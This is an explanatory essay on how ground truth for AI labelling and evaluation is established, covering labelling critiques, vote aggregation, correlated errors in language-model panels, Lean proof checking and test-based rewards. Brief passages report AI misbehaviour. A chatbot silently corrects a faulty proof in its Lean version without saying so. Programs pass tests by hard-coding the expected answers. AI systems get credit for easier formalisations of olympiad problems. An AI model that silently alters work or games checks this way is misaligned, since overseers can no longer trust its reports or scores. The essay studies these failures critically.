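Munir and colleagues' evidence is a review of research on data labelling. They collected 30,897 records from seven computing conferences, covering 2020 to 2025. They cut these to 3,043 with a keyword filter, to 489 by reading titles and abstracts, and to 346 by reading the full texts. At the title-and-abstract stage, a paper needed the support of at least two of three reviewers, and the team discussed disagreements until it reached a consensus. Three researchers then grouped the remaining papers by theme.

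A thematic review can show which problems researchers describe, but not how often they occur, since nobody has pooled the measurements. The selection of papers also favours conferences where critics of current practice publish. About three quarters of the final set came from two conferences on how people work with computers and one on fairness. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, supplied more than half of the original records but only 18 of the final papers, partly because Munir and colleagues applied a stricter keyword filter to it.

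They cite an experiment with "jury learning", which lets a developer choose the make-up of a hypothetical jury of labellers. Changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether content was toxic. On a platform that moderates millions of comments, a change of that size would affect a great many people, though the other 86% of decisions in the experiment stayed the same.

### From "constructed" to "not true"

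People who call ground truth a construction may mean that labels depend on choices, that different choices suit different uses, or that there is no fact of the matter, so no label can be wrong. The Mars and mushroom examples are strong evidence for the first two claims but no evidence for the third.

The Mars team could sort the ground into 14 types or five, but its choice did not determine whether a given patch was bedrock. A rover that drives into deep sand will get stuck under either scheme. People also chose the categories in the mushroom data, but their choice did not change how any mushroom affects the liver. Similarly, a map of a city's sewers and a map of its bus routes show almost entirely different things, but each can be accurate or contain mistakes.

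The radical claim is more plausible where categories have no natural boundaries. Barrett and colleagues found that many of their types of ground shade into one another. A patch halfway between two types has no correct label until somebody draws a line, so the choice of line creates the answer there, though clear examples of either type remain clear.

Questions of value are harder. There may be no single answer, true for everybody, to whether a joke is offensive, though there is still a fact about what share of a particular group finds it offensive. Whether a platform ought to remove the joke is a moral question, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral questions have true answers. Disagreement among labellers can't settle that, because people can disagree about a question that has a true answer, as they once did about whether the earth moves.

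Högberg and colleagues clearly hold that labels depend on choices and that different choices suit different uses. Their wording can be read either way on whether there is a fact of the matter. They prefer to speak of "constructing sense" from data, because "making sense" can imply that a ground truth exists independently and only needs to be identified. But they also write that some "genuinely fresh" craters probably received the wrong label, which assumes that craters have a real age, and they ask whether the mushroom merger introduced errors. Their MRI example also concerns a model that did badly on real scans, whatever its earlier score.

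Munir and colleagues go further, though mainly about subjective tasks such as judging toxicity or safety. They write that no universal truth exists in these tasks and that the correct label is a distribution of people's experiences. By their count, such tasks are the main subject of 99 of the 346 papers, or 28.6%. Phrases such as "the ground truth illusion" suggest that the point applies to all labelling. Yet two of their claims require that a right answer exists. They say that people with direct experience of a subject are more accurate than paid crowdworkers, which is partly why they recommend them, and they warn that a language score can miss a "no" in place of a "yes" in a radiology report.

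Offenhuber, who ties the quality of synthetic data to its purpose, cites other researchers who caution that developers have to agree on how to assess a model even when there is no single correct label. Critics of data sets also have reason to accept that labels can be wrong. If none could be, a data set labelled by a group of bigots would be as good as any other, and Munir and colleagues would have no grounds for complaint.

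### Objections and replies

Some engineers would say that their data are the best representation of natural facts, not a construction. Högberg and colleagues reply that anyone who examines the steps that produced the data will find alternatives that lead to a different ground truth. This is true, but the engineers may still have chosen well, since a constructed representation can be better than the alternatives.

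People who hold that every ground truth is a human construction object to treating experts as oracles or sensors, because medical experts contradict one another and sometimes themselves. This shows that experts are fallible, but not that the facts they are judging are human constructions.

To the objection that more data, or more varied data, would solve the problem, Högberg and colleagues answer that no amount of data can remove the dependence on choices, although it may improve performance. More data could also make some choices matter much less. If a spacecraft photographed all of Mars every week, researchers could date nearly every new crater from the images and would only have to decide how recent a crater must be to count as "fresh".

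Finally, developers may object to the extra work. Högberg and colleagues concede that several ground truths take more resources to build and test than one, but they would weigh this against the harm from models that people trust in the wrong setting.

### What developers would do differently

Högberg and colleagues want developers to build several ground truths for the same problem and report how the results change. They cite a 2019 study of ImageNet by Recht and colleagues, which found that changing only how the pictures were sampled could greatly change classifiers' accuracy. Högberg and colleagues also want the makers of a data set to state the conditions under which its labels apply, explain how other choices might have altered the labels, and consider how often the labels need revision. Conferences would add these points to their checklists for authors and reviewers.

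Sometimes the remedy takes almost no effort. If the mushroom data had kept "unknown" as a third category, cautious users could have merged it with "poisonous" themselves.

Munir and colleagues want to change who has a say in labelling. They would keep the spread of labels rather than take a majority verdict, pay labellers for their time instead of by the piece, and involve them in writing the guidelines. Labellers would also record their judgement calls so that later users could see where the instructions didn't settle the answer. Where models produce the labels, experts from the communities concerned would have a final veto.

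Such a veto makes sense for questions about what a slur means to the people it targets, but on vaccine safety it could let a community with a mistaken belief overrule the evidence. A developer who adopted the proposal would therefore have to decide beforehand which questions are about people's experience and which are about facts that don't depend on it.

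## The view that pooled judgement tracks the truth

When a question has a true answer that no single labeller reliably knows, a developer can ask several people and combine their answers. Researchers use the term "aggregation" for any rule that does this, such as a majority vote or a median. The mathematical case for it is strong, because a large crowd of mediocre judges can be right almost every time. But that result depends on conditions that human crowds often fail to meet, and panels of language models seem to do worse.

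### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known argument for pooling judgements in 1785. He considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, as a jury chooses between guilty and innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement of his theorem. Every member must have the same chance of being right, and that chance must be above one half. The members must also be independent, meaning that one member being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

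Suppose five independent judges are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five people independently judge a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such judges, the majority is right 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 of them to reach 98%.

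By the same arithmetic, when judges are usually wrong, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. If each of the five is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and with 25 judges only 15%. A developer who buys more labels for a question that most people get wrong is therefore more likely to end up with the wrong answer.

Groups whose members differ in ability can also do worse than their best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time. The developer would do better to ask only the first judge, but would have to know which judge was best.

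The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. It therefore applies to whether a patch of Mars is bedrock, but it applies to whether a platform ought to remove a joke only if moral questions have such answers too.

### A modest guarantee for medians

The median of a group's numerical estimates, meaning the middle one when they are put in order, is always at least as close to the truth as half the group, even if the judges are neither independent nor competent. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed the median or lower is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and they make up at least half the group. The same holds in reverse if the truth lies below. Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, the American research institute where the Delphi method began, called it a "near-tautology" that a group's median is at least as good a bet as the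 estimate of a member picked at random (*The Delphi Method*, 1969).

Five people might estimate the height of a tower at 100, 150, 200, 260 and 400 metres. The median, 200, is the closest guess if the tower is 210 metres tall. But if the tower is 500 metres tall, the median is 300 metres out and the two higher guesses are closer.

Dalkey gives a similar guarantee for the mean, whose error is never larger than the average error of the members. For the 210-metre tower, the five people are wrong by 84 metres on average, but their mean guess of 222 metres is wrong by only 12, because the high and low guesses largely cancel out. For the 500-metre tower, everyone guessed too low, so no errors cancel and the mean is wrong by 278 metres, the same as the average error.

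Dalkey himself called this "a very weak statement". It compares the group with a random member rather than its best one, and a group can be more accurate than half its members and still be badly wrong. He also pointed out that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one member, and that a poor procedure may pool it. He ran experiments with students, which are part of the history of the Delphi method, to try to find a better procedure.

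### Weighing labellers without an answer key

A developer with an answer key could test each labeller and give more weight to the good ones. Developers usually buy labels because they have no key. Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene faced the same problem with medical records, in which several doctors might record a patient's history differently and nobody knew the patient's true response. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Applied to crowdworkers, the method has four steps:

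1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate each worker's error rates from them, separately for each true label. One worker might recognise 95% of abusive messages but also call 30% of harmless ones abusive.
3. Use the error rates, and how common each label is, to work out again how probable each label is for each item. Workers with low error rates now count for more.
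4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The reweighting can overturn a majority. Suppose a worker who is right 90% of the time answers "true", two workers who are right 60% of the time answer "false", and the statement was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. If the statement is true, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is false, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the statement is true is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, even though the vote was two to one against.

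The method can also allow for workers who lean towards one answer. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. But the first two wrongly put 40% and 30% of category 2 items in category 1, while the third wrongly puts only 10% of category 1 items in category 2. The probability that the item belongs to category 1 is only 11%. A worker who answers "category 1" nine times out of ten regardless of the item has no influence on the result, because the worker's answer is equally likely whichever category is correct.

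Skene also took part in an early medical application. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) asked ten anaesthetists to judge from records whether 200 patients were fit for elective surgery. They used a method of this kind to estimate each patient's "true" category and to place each anaesthetist on a scale from optimist to pessimist. Because the scale is relative to the group, the researchers could not have learned from the judgements whether all ten were too optimistic.

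### How a shared error passes for competence

Dawid and Skene's method never uses a known answer, so its results depend on assumptions about the workers, including that most of them are better than chance. Three workers who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree with one another as often as three who are each right 20% of the time. Starting from the majority vote assumes that the workers are more often right than wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter note that a single worker who always lies does no harm, since the method can learn to reverse the answers, but that with too many such workers it cannot distinguish true answers from lies.

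The workers must also make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose that two workers copy their answers from the same website, which is right 70% of the time, while a third works alone and is right 80% of the time. The two copiers always agree, so they win every vote and appear perfect in step 2. The third worker, who is actually the most accurate, agrees with them on only 62% of the items and so appears to be the worst. Repeating the steps changes nothing. The developer ends up with labels that are 70% accurate and a calculated confidence of nearly 100%.

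Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare diagnostic tests without a perfect test to check them against. Torrance's thesis, *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (1994), examines what happens to the estimates when the tests' errors depend on one another. Errors can depend on one another even without outright copying, because everyone tends to miss hard items. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to overlook the same difficult ones.

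Each item must also have one true label. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out that Dawid and Skene's method and many of its successors attribute disagreement to unreliable workers rather than ambiguous items. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy. When a message insults only a few workers, a majority vote overrules them on that message alone, but Dawid and Skene's method also gives their answers less weight on every other message. This does less harm in questions about crops or capital cities, where a worker who keeps giving unusual answers is probably making mistakes.

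### How many judges a crowd is worth

People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that a secret ballot makes votes independent in Condorcet's sense. Voters may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. Any such common cause tends to make them right or wrong together, a tendency statisticians call correlated error.

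A small change to the earlier example shows how much accuracy is lost when judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that on five questions out of six each judge is right 80% of the time, and that the sixth question is misleading, so each is right only 20% of the time. Averaged over all the questions, a judge is still right 70% of the time, but five judges now give a correct majority 79% of the time instead of 84%. An enormous crowd gets every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, so it is right at most five times out of six, or 83% of the time, which is slightly less often than five fully independent judges.

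Defenders of Condorcet's theorem can treat the two kinds of question separately, which makes the judges independent within each kind, but the judges are then no longer competent on the misleading questions. The encyclopedia describes this tension as general, since the more common causes one holds fixed to secure independence, the more likely one is to find cases in which most people are wrong. It concludes that larger groups can still be more reliable under plausible conditions, but not that huge groups become infallible.

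Survey statisticians have a formula for how much correlated error costs. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation (r) of 0 means that the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would fluctuate. For n independent judges, this is one judge's variance divided by n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the group's average fluctuates as much as that of a smaller independent group.

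With a correlation r of just 0.1, 100 judges count as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about nine independent judges. Adding another 900 would still leave the number below ten, because it can never exceed 1/r. In the example with the misleading questions, the correlation is about 0.24, so a crowd of any size counts as at most about four independent judges.

A developer with a fixed budget therefore often gains more from finding a different kind of judge than from hiring more of the same kind. Some rating systems apply this idea by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. But the developer can't calculate r from the labels alone, because they need some questions with known answers to tell shared knowledge from shared mistakes.

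### Panels of language models

Developers now often use several language models in place of a crowd, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving many models questions with known answers.

For *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used the published results of two leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model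 and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Random choice is a lenient baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People can mistake Sydney for the capital of Australia without copying one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter baseline by using other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. For a developer who needs correct labels, though, a mistake shared because it is tempting does as much damage as any other shared mistake.

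In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human labellers counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority answer was correct 72% of the time, whereas Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others.

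Other tasks gave similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

| Task | Source | Models | Effective number | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
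|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | Kohli | 9 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | Kohli | 9 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation | Kohli | 9 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better reply to a prompt | Kohli | 9 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | not given | 84.3% | 90.5% |

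The last column slightly overstates how well a single model would do, because the researchers needed the correct answers to find out which model was best. A developer without those answers might have picked a worse one.

Unanimous judgements were also less reliable than they seem. On Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed about 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%, as one would expect if it counts shared errors as evidence of competence. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Using models from different companies did not help much either, since each of the three most similar pairs of models came from two different companies.

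Some of these "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that divided the human labellers. A model that rejects a narrow majority's reading may have chosen another reasonable one. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the nine models still counted as only 2.67 judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

For comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human labellers count as four to six independent judges on the same sentence tasks. The comparison is biased in the humans' favour, because their own majority answers were treated as correct. It also treats the labellers as interchangeable, which hides any tendency of particular people to err together.

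Forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Based on earlier research, the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. By the formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as 1.2 judges, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human range also comes from different questions, but the gap is still large.

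Adding many more models has helped very little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three of the same kinds of task. Measured by right and wrong answers, the panel counted as about two judges. It reproduced the whole spread of human answers, including the minority ones, about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. The paper's projections suggest that even an unlimited number of similar models would do no better than four people.

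Li and colleagues had more success choosing panels carefully. They checked every possible panel of five or seven models and found that the most accurate models never formed the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with weaker but less similar models raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, and they needed questions with known answers to find the better panels.

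A panel can be useful even when its effective number of judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for products in online shops. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed every one of its members. Such a panel can be worth using, as long as its 21 judgements aren't treated as independent.

These shared mistakes also affect tests in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marked weaker models too generously, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It marked stronger models too harshly, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

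### The "surprisingly popular" answer

All these methods struggle when most judges share a misconception and only a minority know better. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, offer a way to find that minority. They asked people, for example, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people would not have helped, because both sides were about equally sure.

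Prelec and colleagues therefore ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will say yes. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Those who think Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered because they can see why others would make the mistake. Both groups predict a high share of yes votes, so the actual share falls short and "no" is surprisingly popular.

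The underlying model has two possible worlds. Suppose that 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall in between, at an average of, say, 75%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say "yes" and 40% say "no". The rule chooses "no" because it gets more than the predicted 25%. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say "yes", more than the predicted 75%, and the rule would correctly choose "yes". A majority vote gives "yes" in both worlds.

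Prelec and colleagues prove that, with enough people who reason ideally, the rule always finds the best answer the evidence allows. They also tested it by asking real people 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which they had recorded confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

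The art study shows how the surprisingly popular rule can help even experts. Gallery professionals knew that most works sell for less than $30,000, so they hesitated to call an unfamiliar piece expensive. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time, because the professionals shared the same caution and pooling their votes compounded it. The rule corrected this by accepting "expensive" when only about a quarter of the panel chose it.

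The size of the gain depended heavily on the questions. The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals, but every question named the state's largest city, which is the kind of misleading question the rule is designed for. On 80 trivia questions answered by 39 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, it cut errors by only 14%. For most of those questions, the workers' average prediction of how others would answer was close to an even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority. People who have no idea what others think tend to guess 50%, which brings the rule's result closer to that of an ordinary vote.

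The rule can't supply knowledge that the crowd lacks. If nobody has heard of Harrisburg, or if the available evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer will be wrong. Prelec and colleagues also warn that on controversial topics someone could help a favoured answer win by dishonestly predicting that few people will choose it. They suggest paying people for accurate predictions to discourage this.

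The rule can also fail when people answer honestly but underestimate how common a false belief is. Suppose that 10% of a crowd think the moon landings were faked, but the crowd predicts, on average, that only 5% think so. "Faked" is then the surprisingly popular answer, and the rule would choose it even though 90% of the crowd are right.

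## How much can be checked without anyone's opinion

A developer who can check an answer directly does not need to pool opinions about it. The check can also replace the labeller in training. A model attempts a problem many times, a program rewards each attempt with 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They can also score a model without training it by counting the problems it solves.

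### Proofs that a program can check

The strongest checks are in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A language model may have written the proof, but the kernel is ordinary software that applies fixed rules.

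Human referees struggle to offer the same assurance. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no way of packing spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years checking the proof and were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then organised a computer check, which took from 2003 to 2014.

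AI has made these checks much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to write the proof in Lean, whereas OpenAI took 17 hours. The estimate is rough, because Cook simply assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, OpenAI was more than 700 times faster.

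Some proofs are now too long for anyone to referee. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Xataka goes through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks about any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The Riemann proof did well on all four. Its statement used a one-line definition already in Lean's shared library, which Alpöge had not written, and every version of the kernel accepted the proof.

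In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the proof. This is a fair point about understanding, but Lean differs from an expert as a source of ground truth because anyone who doubts its result can recheck the proof with a kernel that someone else wrote.

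### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, and a day later it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the mistakes, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

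About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did, as Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) and thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean catches errors. The three papers shared a single mistake, which was more likely than not to fall among the roughly 55% of papers that had no code anyway. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the checked proofs, because it rejects any proof in which a wrong sign breaks a step.

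Without such a check, even a developer can be wrong about its own model's proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI had a model try ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. The company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, it thought at least five attempts were probably right, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. One attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

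A paper can come with Lean code that does not check its main result. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's count of 290 theorems with code in the October release. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture.

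### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A reader can spot a missing theorem by comparing the code with the paper. A theorem that looks right but means something else is harder to notice. Slides by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, include a simple proof that the square of an odd number is odd. The code defines a whole number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, zero or above.

Suppose that whoever typed this definition left out the 2, so that n is odd if n = k + 1. Then every number except zero is odd, including 2, because 2 = 1 + 1. Lean will still accept a proof that the square of an odd number is odd, because the square of any number above zero is also above zero. Every step is valid and the theorem has the right name, but it is now a trivial fact about positive numbers. The kernel cannot detect the mistake, because the code contains no record of what the writer meant by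 "odd".

Someone therefore has to read the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes this as worthwhile, since Fermat's Last Theorem takes hundreds of pages to prove but very few words to state. It was especially worthwhile for the Riemann hypothesis because other people had already written and used the definition.

Formal checking settles less when the question is complicated. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and called this part of a Millennium Prize problem. It released the Lean code later. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematician Peter Woit objects that the code establishes only "weak existence". The official description of the problem excludes this unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and Woit says OpenAI has not done so. Lean can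 confirm the theorem, but people have to read the prize rules to decide whether it answers the question.

A written proof can also be wrong when its Lean version is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, while the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof.

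Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem but argue that it doesn't verify the paper's proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. A training reward based only on Lean therefore favours true theorems but gives the model no incentive to explain them correctly.

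Loose translation can also inflate test scores. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), users complained that AI systems were getting credit for olympiad problems whose formal versions were easier than the originals.

### Tests, instruments and events

Most computer code comes with tests instead of a proof. A developer runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose a model has to write a program that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by four will pass, although it will be wrong about 2100. A program that stores the two expected answers will also pass. Training on these tests rewards both programs as much as a correct one.

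More tests would narrow the gap, and a formal proof can cover every possible input. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* mentions that engineers use such proofs for chip designs and that researchers in France used the same approach to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. But a proof about benefits software shows only that the program matches a written specification. If whoever wrote the specification misread the law, the program can still pay the wrong amount.

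Comparing a model's prediction with a measurement gives a numerical error rather than a pass or fail. If a weather model predicts 21 degrees and the thermometer reads 18, the error is 3 degrees, and training adjusts the model to make such errors smaller on average. This doesn't require anyone's opinion of the weather, though the reading still depends on where somebody put the thermometer.

An event can serve as ground truth for a forecast. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

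(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by giving the probability they believe. Suppose a model's evidence supports 70%. If it outputs 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it outputs 90%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better. In general, if the believed probability is q and the stated probability is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest when p equals q.

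People still have to decide what happened. If the question was whether there would be a ceasefire by 30 June, someone must decide whether a six-hour truce counts. Question writers can reduce such disputes by defining "ceasefire" and naming the deciding source in advance, but choosing the definition and the source also takes judgement.

Forecasts also take time to supply a training signal, since a prediction about 2040 can't be checked until 2040. Developers can instead ask the model about past events, provided it has not already read about the outcome.

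### Claims and their sources

A developer can check many other claims against a document. The easiest check is whether the document exists. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers in the medical index PubMed, and Retraction Watch reports that about one in 277 of those from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The auditors used AI to tell invented references from real ones with abbreviated titles, so even this check was not purely mechanical.

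A cited document can be real and still not support the claim. Bing cited a real *Financial Times* article for Boris Johnson's supposed indictment, but the article did not report one. Someone has to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim, which is easy for a date and harder for a summary of a long argument.

The source itself can be wrong. Retraction Watch describes a psychology paper on how generative AI affects people's confidence at work, which *Time* and *Futurism* covered. The journal retracted it after its author refused to share the data with the editors. A model that repeated the finding and cited *Time* would have passed a comparison with its source. Such a comparison measures only whether a model reports its documents faithfully, so to exclude cases like this one, a developer has to decide which publications to trust and how often to look for retractions.

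### Whether models can tell what is checkable

Many practical questions mix facts that a program can check with matters of judgement. For example, a rule might require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. Using AI systems to apply thousands of such rules requires some way to sort the conditions into these two kinds.

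*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, October 2026) tested whether language models can tell which conditions a fixed procedure can check and which need judgement. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and two versions of Claude labelled 832 conditions from six collections, including the EU's AI Act, guidance from the American financial regulator FINRA and the rules of an AI system that handles credit. The study used about 22,000 model calls, with variations in the instructions and wording.

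The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa between 0.92 and 0.99 for each pair. On 231 conditions from regulations, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as checkable, while Llama classified 145 as checkable. But GPT-4o classified more of the credit system's 73 rules as checkable than Llama did (62 against 48), so a developer could not simply pick the more cautious model.

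Rhodes also looked at what happens if a developer accepts only the conditions that all four models call checkable. On the regulations, 97% of these were checkable, but the developer would have missed about four fifths of the checkable conditions. On the credit rules, the models made the same mistakes as one another, and the figure fell to 83%. One rule forbade the system to record a customer's consent unless the customer had given it. The system fills in the "consent" field itself, so although the rule looks easy to check there, the check would only confirm what the system had recorded.

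To avoid relying on the models' opinions, Rhodes had a model write the actual check for each rule, then tested whether the check used trustworthy fields, responded when those fields changed and survived rewording. Of the 20 credit rules that passed, 17 (85%) were actually checkable. That rate is barely better than under unanimity, which let through more than twice as many rules. A check could also pass while covering only part of its rule, and one passed after testing only one of three clauses.

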